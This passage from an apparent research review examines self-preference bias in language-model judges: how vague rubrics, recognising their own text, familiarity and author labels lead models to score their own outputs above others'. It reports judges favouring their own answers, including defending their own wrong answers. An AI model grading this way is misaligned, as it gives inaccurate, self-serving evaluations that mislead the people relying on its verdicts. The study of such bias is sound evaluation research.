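3. **Definitions written by others help, while the judge's own do not.** In the 1989 experiments, people's self-ratings fell only when they had to use somebody else's criteria. If J writes the rubric, the stated weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and J leads K by 0.24 however precise the rubric is. A rubric by K isn't neutral either, since it puts K ahead whenever v is below 0.5. The best author is therefore someone with no answer in the contest. The judge must also use the definition, as Roy and Liersch's drivers had to before the gap in their ratings shrank. Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric which lists criteria still leaves the judge to decide their relative importance. When they gave four judges a list of six, one judge's estimated weights moved further from the target, although its verdicts became more accurate.

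4. **Relatives benefit**, to the extent that they write alike. The similar model in the example gets most of J's advantage, with 0.68 to J's 0.72. This affects how researchers should measure bias. With v at 1, J appears biased by 0.24 if they compare it with K, but by only 0.04 if they compare it with the similar model. Pombal and colleagues found that most judges were also too generous to their relatives. Ansari and colleagues found a family bias of 1.27 places, but their average includes each judge's verdicts on its own answers. Membership of a family is an imperfect guide, as the two Gemma models with different priorities show. Favour towards an unrelated model with a similar style would be better evidence for the shared-standard account, because a judge might mistake a close relative's answer for its own.

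5. **Broad negative criteria need separate treatment.** Some criteria describe faults, such as "is overly verbose", and a yes costs the answer points. The human findings suggest that a broader fault should be easier to find in oneself, because the people in the 1989 experiments accepted negative traits more readily when they could use more criteria. The shared-standard account suggests the opposite, since a judge that usually writes 400 words won't see 400 words as too many. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on negative criteria, with the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict on the judge's own output rising by a further 8%. That fits the shared-standard account, but they compared negative criteria with positive ones, not broad faults with narrow ones. If researchers pool positive and negative criteria, opposite effects could cancel out.

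### Which criteria are riskiest?

The table ranks six common criteria from lowest to highest predicted risk, mainly by how much discretion each leaves the judge. The last column shows how often pairs of judges in Cao and colleagues' data agreed on which response had more of the quality. For tone, it shows agreement on which response was warmer, and for overall helpfulness, agreement on which was better.

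| Criterion | Reason for its place | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A program can check a limit such as "at most 100 words". | 85% |
| Factual accuracy | Most claims are true or false whatever the judge values, but a judge may believe its own mistakes. | 83% |
| Completeness | The judge decides which points an answer needs, and probably included those points in its own. | 91% |
| Tone | A good tone could be warm, formal or calm, and each has a fuzzy boundary. | 90% |
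| Originality | It could refer to ideas, wording or structure, and depends on what the judge compares the answer with. | 83% |
| Overall helpfulness | It combines all the other qualities, with no stated weights. | 74% |

The ranking is most secure at its two ends. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes tone and helpfulness as inherently harder to judge reliably than format or length limits, on which a judge's decisions are almost deterministic. Originality's place is the least certain, because a judge might find its own ideas obvious and mark them down.

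The agreement figures don't follow the ranking closely. Judges agreed more about completeness than about factual accuracy, perhaps because it is easier to see which of two answers covers more than to check what either claims. With a yes/no criterion for completeness, the judge must also decide how much coverage is enough. The "formatting" that Cao and colleagues asked about is also a matter of degree, not a limit that a program can check. Unlike the other figures, the one for overall helpfulness includes choices that judges might have reversed if the responses had swapped places.

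Factual accuracy is a problem for the second prediction. If disagreement were a reliable sign of risk, accuracy would be riskier than completeness. Accuracy may be risky even when the criterion is perfectly clear, because a model that believes a falsehood will probably write it and then approve it. In Pombal and colleagues' medical data, criteria about completeness produced no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which also casts doubt on the middle of the ranking.

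### Where the analogy may fail

People who rate themselves always know whom they are rating, but model judges often see answers without names. A judge that can't identify its own answer can't favour it in order to look good, so the predictions above depend on the part of the human effect that has other causes. If much of the human effect comes from wanting to look good, as the experiments by Logg and colleagues suggest, vagueness could affect judges much less than it affects people.

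The model that wrote an answer may also have written it without the rubric. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the models answered a physician's question, and only the judges received the five criteria. This fits the shared-standard account, because each model had to rely on its own standard for a good answer. If J and K had both been told that thoroughness and concision counted equally, they might both have written answers scoring 0.6 on each, and J's lead would disappear at every value of v. We should therefore expect less self-preference when the writer and the judge work from the same instructions, even vague ones.

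Finally, people rate their own traits, whereas model judges rate texts. Someone deciding whether they are a good driver can recall flattering examples from years of driving, but every judge sees the whole answer. In a direct comparison it also sees the rival answer, while people often know little about the peers they compare themselves with. This difference may matter a great deal because the students in Liang and colleagues' study claimed more superiority on positive traits that were broader, but not on those that were more open to interpretation. A single text contains far fewer kinds of behaviour than a person's life, so most of the vagueness in a rubric may be openness to interpretation, which made no difference to the students' claims.

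## Experiments on recognition, familiarity and author labels

The author-knowledge and shared-standard accounts predict different results when researchers change what a judge knows about a text's author. If judges favour text they recognise as their own, a judge that gets better at recognising its own text should favour it more, and a false label should lead it to favour someone else's text. If judges favour text that fits their own standard, neither change should matter. Most of the experiments below gave judges loose criteria or none, so either process could have affected the judgments.

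### Recognising one's own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, without author labels. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another it had to pick the better summary.

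The instructions for the quality test contained almost nothing about quality. In them, the user needed "the better summary for my records" and asked, "Can you tell me which summary you prefer?" A separate version showed one summary at a time and asked for a score from 1 to 5, without defining any of the scores.

The table shows each model's average confidence when picking its own summary in the two tests. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. The last two rows show GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

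| Judge | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on the same collection to recognise its own summaries | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

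Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4 clearly recognised and preferred its own summaries. Some of that preference was deserved, since human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more strongly than the annotators did. Its preference was strongest over human-written summaries, which the annotators did not rate. Later studies, including a re-analysis of these results, try to measure how much of the preference is deserved.

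When GPT-3.5 learned to recognise its own summaries, its preference for them rose by a similar amount. Panickssery and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that recognising its own text leads a judge to prefer it. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, and found that recognition and preference were still correlated.

The last row of the table suggests a less interesting explanation. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary, a task unrelated to authorship, made it pick its own CNN/DailyMail summaries far less often in both tests. The prompts for the different tasks were nearly identical, so the model may have kept picking longer summaries whatever the question was. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might keep picking that summary when asked which is better.

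In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 newer models and found that recognition depends heavily on the set-up. Models did better when comparing two texts than when seeing only one, and their accuracy also varied between summaries, code and conversation. Much of the apparent recognition came from models claiming as their own whichever text they judged better. When models compared two texts, their preferences explained 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text. Models could usually pick out their own text next to a weaker model's, but often did worse than chance next to a stronger model's.

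The link between recognition and preference could therefore run the other way, with a judge claiming a text as its own because it prefers it. Most models still recognized their own text somewhat better than chance against rivals that people rate equally highly, so preference doesn't fully explain recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), however, ten models did little better than guessing when asked which of them had written a text, and most rarely accepted that a text was their own.

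St. Amand and colleagues also trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to 805 general instructions. In the most effective version of the training, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of the seven versions.

St. Amand and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, after which it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim text by a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. This is better evidence for the author-knowledge account than the 2024 result, because getting better at recognising style would not by itself make a judge favour a rival. But the training also rewarded GPT-OSS for picking Qwen's text, and it may have learned to do that whatever the question. We could test this by training another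 copy of GPT-OSS to pick out Qwen's text under Qwen's name. If that raised Qwen's ranking just as much, the belief about authorship would not explain the rise.

### Familiar text

A judge might also favour its own text because it finds the text familiar, without having any idea who wrote it. Researchers usually measure familiarity with perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a particular model. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step they give every possible next token a probability. If the N tokens of a text had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

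perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two tokens in a text, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had four equally likely tokens to choose from at each step. Text that the model could easily have written has a low perplexity, even if someone else wrote it.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri examined whether low perplexity explains self-preference. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Eight models judged the same pairs of answers, using instructions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The instructions listed factors to consider, such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of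 detail", without defining them or specifying their relative weights.

GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. It agreed with people in 94.5% of comparisons where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as a measure of bias. This difference may overstate the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. An unrelated judge with a good general sense of which model is better might also have sided with GPT-4 too often when its answer was worse.

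In one example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that it can't see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gives a list. Both people and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The instructions don't specify whether such a disclaimer makes an answer more accurate or less helpful. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may favor the one that more closely follows the policies it has learned. This is very close to the shared-standard account.

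They could not get perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested their idea on the six other judges. Four of these favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. At a given perplexity, the same four judges picked their own text about as often as other models' text, as the shared-standard account predicts. However, two of the four, Vicuna 7B and a model from the OpenAssistant project, showed almost no self-preference or slightly undervalued their own answers, even though their own text had lower perplexity for them than other models' text. Favouring familiar text is therefore not enough to produce self-preference, perhaps because a weak model can still rate its own answers as bad when they are familiar to it. Pombal and colleagues also found that, on yes/no criteria, some self-preference remained among outputs with similarly low perplexity and was greater for outputs the judge recognised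 as its own.

Familiarity and recognition are also hard to separate, because a judge could use familiarity as a clue to authorship. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next token in their own and each other's answers. Each model was least uncertain on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In those with about 70 billion, the drop in uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among roughly 10% to 33% fewer options at each step. Large models therefore process their own text differently even if, like those in *Know Thyself?*, they can't correctly say that they wrote it. However, *From Simulation to Enaction* presented the text as the model's own earlier reply, whereas a judge usually sees it inside a user's message.

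### Judging choices instead of prose

These explanations would be easier to tell apart if a model's work reflected its preferences but not its writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced such work in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by giving ten models a list of 200 story constraints, each a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or the style. Each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for writing one story, and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. Nobody wrote the stories, and every model chose from the same sentences, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording.

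The models' selections were still recognisable. A simple program correctly identified the model behind 50.7% of selections by comparing each one with the most similar others, against 10% by chance. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 constraints, while two random selections would share about two. Other models were less consistent, and Mistral Large 3 was only slightly more consistent than chance.

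The same ten models then judged every selection three times with its source hidden, for a total of 9,000 judgements. They scored each one from 1 to 7 on originality, dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another), coherence and tellability (whether the story would be worth telling). Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on average than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower, and the smaller of two Qwen models scored its own 0.90 lower.

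These raw differences don't show bias, because some models made better selections than others. Nearly every judge gave high scores to Kimi's selections, for example. Chae and colleagues therefore used the following statistical model:

score = average + b × own + judge + selector + selection

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms account for strict and generous judges, for models that make good or bad selections, and for differences between individual selections. Suppose the average score is 4.5, a judge usually scores 0.5 below average, and its selections usually score 0.8 above average. We would expect it to give its own selections 4.8, so if it gives them 5.0, b is 0.2.

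With all ten judges, b was 0.181. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between selections. On each dimension, at least 81% of their scores were one of two adjacent numbers. Such a judge scores its own selections about the same as everything else, which looks like favour if other judges consider those selections poor. Without these two judges, b fell to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). On originality it was −0.133, so judges were slightly harsher on their own selections. This fits the earlier suggestion that a judge may find its own ideas obvious.

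The result depends on leaving out two judges, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, letting the size of the bias differ between them. The average bias was again 0.181, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible with either no bias or a moderate one. The individual judges' biases had a standard deviation of 0.41, so some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down, a pattern the shared-standard account allows for.

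A subjective rubric was therefore not enough to make judges favour their own work in general. This counts against the shared-standard account, under which we would expect some self-preference here. The models chose constraints by their own idea of what is useful for a story, without seeing the rubric, and then judged those choices on qualities as open as originality. The account could still hold if models apply different standards to "useful for a story" than to "original" or "coherent". The rubric also described both ends of each scale in the researchers' words, which may have left judges less room to apply their own definitions.

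Chae and colleagues argue that the result also counts against familiarity, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This argument is less convincing, because a familiar combination of constraints may not have low perplexity when every sentence comes from the same list and appears in random order.

In contrast, all eight judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, although those answers also carried no names. The answers were ordinary prose, so the judges could recognise their own way of writing or simply like it. The two studies also measured bias differently. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own near the top.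 Chae and colleagues accounted for strictness but never asked judges to compare selections directly, which might have revealed favouritism that the scores did not.

### Telling the judge who made it

Chae and colleagues' other experiment added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored similarly in the blind test. The judge then scored each selection both when it was labelled "your own selection" and when it was attributed to "another language model". With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 judgements.

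Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not they had made them. With that label, their own selections averaged 4.92 and other models' averaged 4.91. With the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. Chae and colleagues had matched the selections on each judge's earlier scores, so similar averages within each label were expected. The difference between the labels is more informative, because it arises when the same judge scores the same selection.

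Compared with blind scoring, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by about 0.28, averaged over the ten judges. Around two thirds of the gap between the two labels was therefore a penalty for work attributed to other models. Six judges showed both effects, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably showed only the increase and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. Some of the penalty may be unrelated to whether the selection was the judge's own, because the phrase "another language model" explicitly identifies the selection as machine-made and "your own selection" doesn't.

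The label effect is good evidence that a judge's belief that it made an output can change its verdict. The shared-standard account can't explain this by itself, because the constraints were the same under both labels. But the experiment doesn't show that judges form such beliefs without labels. In the blind test, they apparently either didn't form them or didn't act on them consistently.

Panickssery and colleagues had also tested labels in 2024, naming the source of each summary correctly or swapping the names. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so its preference mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels did not affect Llama 2's preference on either collection. The XSUM summaries were a single sentence and the CNN/DailyMail ones three or four lines, so perhaps labels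 matter more when there is less text to judge. That would also fit the large label effect on selections that contained none of the models' own writing.

### Is the label effect larger for vague criteria?

The four dimensions used by Chae and colleagues allow a rough test of the effect of vagueness, although the study was not designed for that purpose. The table paraphrases their descriptions of the lowest and highest scores. The label effect is how much higher a selection scored when it was labeled as the judge's "own" than when it was labeled as another model's. The blind effect is the value of b for the eight remaining judges.

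| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 7 | Label effect | Blind effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Changing one constraint doesn't affect the others | Each constraint shapes what the others mean, giving the story depth | 0.57 | 0.039 |
| Originality | Predictable and conventional | Unpredictable and fresh | 0.53 | −0.133 |
| Tellability | No conflict, question or stake to interest an audience | A clear conflict, question or stake | 0.32 | 0.065 |
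| Coherence | Contradictions that no story could resolve | No contradictions or logical tensions | 0.29 | 0.042 |

Coherence is probably the clearest of the four criteria, because a judge can check whether two constraints contradict each other. Dimensionality is probably the vaguest, because it's hard to say when one constraint shapes the meaning of another, or how much depth deserves a 5 instead of a 6. The label effect was about twice as large for dimensionality as for coherence, as we would expect if vague criteria leave more room for bias. Without the two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the effect was 0.68 for dimensionality and 0.27 for coherence.

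Tellability fits this pattern less well. Whether a story is worth telling seems as open a question as whether it is fresh, but the label effect for tellability was close to that for coherence. The rubric may make tellability clearer by naming three things to look for, though it's easy to find such explanations once the results are known. Tellability scores were also high, averaging about 5.5 for other models' selections in the blind test, which left less room for a flattering label to raise them. With only four dimensions and no independent measure of how vague each one is, the results are weak evidence at best of a link between vagueness and label effects.

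The blind effects show no such pattern. They are close to zero for three dimensions and negative for originality, one of the vaguer ones. If vagueness matters here, it seems to give a judge more room to act on a belief about who made something, but not to create favouritism when the judge has no such belief.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 first rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24, excitement by 0.21 and overall quality by 0.20. It lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12 and made no clear difference to expected effectiveness.

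Novelty and excitement are arguably vaguer than feasibility, so the order again fits the prediction. But vagueness can't explain why the feasibility score fell, because a clear criterion should only shrink the favour towards zero. Perhaps the judges associated their own ideas with boldness and impracticality, or treated more novel proposals as harder to carry out. In either case, a label can trigger a stereotype as well as general approval, and averaging all the criteria would hide the difference.

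### Assigned identities

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether a model's preferences depend on which model it believes it is. The latest version reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. No model graded its own answers. Most of the experiments used a word-association task in which a model is given two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a series of words, such as "love" and "terrible", and writes one of the names next to each word.

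On its public website, GPT-4o favoured itself in 98% of its answers, pairing its own name with good words and Gemini's with bad ones. When Lehr and colleagues used the same model through OpenAI's API, the figure was 53%, close to chance. They suspected that the model hadn't been given its name there, because the website supplies it in a hidden instruction. When they added the line "You are ChatGPT", the figure rose to 94%. When they told the model that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%, meaning that it favoured Gemini almost every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, and had no significant preference between the two names when told that it was GPT.

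The preference also followed the name "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented, so a name's reputation can't explain all of it. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to produce the preference either, since telling models "You are not ChatGPT" often made them favour the rival more. Models could still have favoured the name they were given because they were playing a role. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out by also telling models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results. This test isn't conclusive, because a model playing ChatGPT might sincerely present its praise of ChatGPT as neutral.

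The effect was much smaller in more realistic tasks. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate a job applicant who had praised one model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity, but the differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. For example, when told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to an applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively.

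The word task had no criterion, while the applications and products gave the model something relevant to assess, so the smaller effect could mean that preferences have less influence when the model has more information to judge by. But the tasks also differed in format. A forced choice between two names can turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous result, whereas a rating scale shows how slight it is. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much a clearer criterion would help.

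Several models seem to associate whatever they take themselves to be with good things, though Lehr and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply consciousness or a human sense of self. The association is a possible mechanism for the author-knowledge account, in which a judge extends the same approval to text it takes to be its own. Lehr and colleagues also point out that something like the shared-standard account could explain the earlier link between recognition and preference. Their experiments don't rule this out, because no model judged its own writing.

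They may also help to explain why labels had such different effects in other studies. The "own" label raised scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but adding models' names slightly reduced the bias in the medical study. A name can trigger self-preference only if the judge recognises it as its own, and when Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. Ansari and colleagues used much newer models, which may identify their own names more reliably. Alternatively, those judges may already have detected their own style and acted on it, so that correct names added little. Swapping the names on the medical answers would help to settle this by showing whether the judges' preference follows the name or the text.

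## Studies that control for answer quality and for uncertainty

The simplest measure of self-preference is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. This rate depends on the quality of the judge's answers as well as on any bias toward them. *Who Judges Matters* separates the two for model families by comparing how often a judge prefers its own family's answers with how often judges from other families prefer them. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers in 62.0% of comparisons, while judges from other families preferred them in 54.4%. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, although Yi's win rate alone suggests no bias because its answers were weaker. Across the four families in the study, the uncorrected win rate had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

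Comparing judges on the same answers deals with this problem, but it can't show which judge is right. Three other studies use an outside standard. The first uses an answer key, the second a panel of other models, and the third human scores. All three account for differences in answer quality, but they are less successful at separating self-preference from the ordinary mistakes of an uncertain judge, which probably become more common as criteria get vaguer.

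### Answer keys

Chen, Wei and colleagues used three sets of tasks with known right answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU), and programming tasks checked by running tests (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

The overall win rate is what Chen, Wei and colleagues call the self-preference ratio. To split it into deserved and undeserved votes, they looked at comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct:

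legitimate self-preference ratio = votes for own correct answers ÷ all votes for own answers

harmful self-preference propensity = votes for own wrong answers ÷ comparisons in which only the other answer is correct

The table shows the results for two of the largest judges.

| Judge and task | Overall win rate | Legitimate ratio | Harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
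| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, code | 35.1% | 81.0% | 44.1% |

When either model voted for its own answer, the answer usually deserved the vote. Models that were better at a task generally voted for their own answers more often and judged answers to that task more accurately.

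The last column looks worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to stand by the ones they make. Qwen's 86.2% on maths is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally, including some that probably supplied few cases. A model as small as Llama 3.2 1B can rarely have solved a problem that Qwen2.5 72B got wrong. Qwen picked its own wrong answer every time against five of the opponents, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. It may also have picked its wrong answers simply because it believed they were correct.

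The instructions to the judges happened to differ between tasks. Chen, Wei and colleagues asked about the "quality" of maths and MMLU answers, but for code they asked which program was more accurate and told the judge to consider whether each would pass the tests. If vague instructions encouraged harmful votes, we might expect fewer for code. Averaged over the eleven judges, the harmful propensity was 53% for maths, 58% for MMLU and 51% for code. These differences are small, and the tasks differ too much in other ways for them to count for or against the hypothesis. The researchers expect self-preference to carry over to subjective tasks, partly because these contain checkable elements, such as factual claims in a persuasive essay, but they didn't test this.

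### Verdicts from other models

Open-ended questions have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, instead took the majority verdict of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, is:

DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives the same answers

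For example, when Qwen2.5 72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The panel gave it 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested a slight bias in its own favor.

Chen, Wang and colleagues justify the score with a simple model of how a judge votes. If δ is how much better the judge's own answer is and b is the judge's bias towards it, the chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is then the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). If b is 0.4 and the two answers are equally good (δ = 0), the bias raises the judge's chance of picking its own answer from 50% to 60%. If its own answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises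 the chance only from 95% to 97%. A fixed bias therefore matters most when the answers are close in quality. This suggests that vagueness could also increase self-preference by making two answers look closer in quality, so that the same bias decides more verdicts.

The study used 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of German texts to translate into English. Small models generally had the highest DBG scores. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models had higher harmful propensities. A judge's mistakes affect the two measures differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

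Style explains some of the self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no instruction training, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. These drops fit the shared-standard account if judges like their own way of writing, and the author-knowledge account if they recognise it as their own.

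All of these scores depend on the panel being right. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of AlpacaEval answers, and the people gave Llama 3.1 70B a win rate of 63%, close to the panel's 66%. But the people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the pairs, and with those win rates we would expect them to agree on about 54 by chance.

### Human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the reference. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then scored the answers using the same rubric. Spiliopoulou and colleagues analysed the scores with this model:

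judge's score = average + strictness + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + dimension

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the bonus it gives its own answers. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's 0.40. Like the model used by Chae and colleagues, this model accounts for some judges being stricter or more generous than others. It also estimates β separately for each judge, which accounts for judges that barely distinguish between answers.

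The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than predicted. The increases were small, around 0.02 when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores.

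The results for individual dimensions are a problem for the vagueness hypothesis. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was higher on logical correctness, which is arguably the clearest of the six. Its instructions are to judge whether an answer is correct and accurate, and to ignore style and presentation. Helpfulness is much vaguer. Its instructions list twelve unweighted considerations, from "solution elegance" to how interesting the answer is, yet the bias on helpfulness didn't stand out. The greater bias on correctness would make sense if judges believe their own mistakes are correct.

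The scales may exaggerate this contrast. Correctness had three possible scores and helpfulness had seven. If both run from 0 to 1, moving up one step adds 0.5 for correctness and 0.17 for helpfulness, so the same one-step favour would look three times as large for correctness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also used 90% confidence intervals, so about five of the 54 estimates (nine judges on six dimensions) would look significant even if no judge were biased.

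Noise in the human scores can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a model's answers are 0.04 better than average and the judge scores them perfectly. If half of the variation in the human scores is noise, β comes out at 0.5 instead of 1, and the analysis attributes 0.02 of the model's advantage to quality and 0.02 to favour. Strong models would then appear to favour themselves and weak models to judge themselves harshly, which is roughly the pattern Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. They warn that variation between raters could inflate their estimates, although the results were similar when they used scores from other models as the reference.

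People probably give noisier scores on vague criteria, so this problem could make vagueness look like a cause of bias. But it doesn't easily explain the result for correctness, because the human raters agreed more on correctness (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on conciseness, faithfulness and soundness of reasoning (about 0.15).

Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that most models favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries. The scoring instructions for each dimension were the same for both, so this difference comes from the tasks and not the wording of the criteria. Answering a question may give a writer more freedom than summarising an article, leaving more room for a judge's own style. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest another explanation, that judges may have seen the older summarisation datasets in training and learned which summaries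 to prefer.

### How uncertainty can look like bias

A judge's harmful propensity can rise even if the judge doesn't favour its own answers. Suppose it picks the worse of two answers 10% of the time under a clear criterion and 40% of the time under a vague one, regardless of who wrote them. When its own answer is the worse one, it will then vote for that answer four times as often under the vague criterion.

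Mistakes can also distort the DBG score. Let w be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers should win, and e the share of comparisons it gets wrong, whoever wrote the better answer. It wrongly votes for itself in e × (1 − w) of all comparisons and wrongly votes against itself in e × w. An unbiased judge's DBG score is therefore:

DBG score = e × (1 − w) − e × w = e × (1 − 2w)

| Share of comparisons its answers should win | Clear criterion (10% mistakes) | Vague criterion (40% mistakes) |
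|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6 points | +24 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 80% | −6 points | −24 points |

A vague criterion makes a weak model look biased towards itself and a strong one look biased against itself. This may explain the self-preference score of 41.7 points that Chen, Wang and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 0.5B. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so it would score 42 points if they deserved to win 8% of comparisons. That rate is plausible for such a small model against one with 70 billion parameters. Roytburg and colleagues later tested Qwen2.5 0.5B on the same dataset. It gave its own losing answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' losing answers 50.0%, so it was probably guessing.

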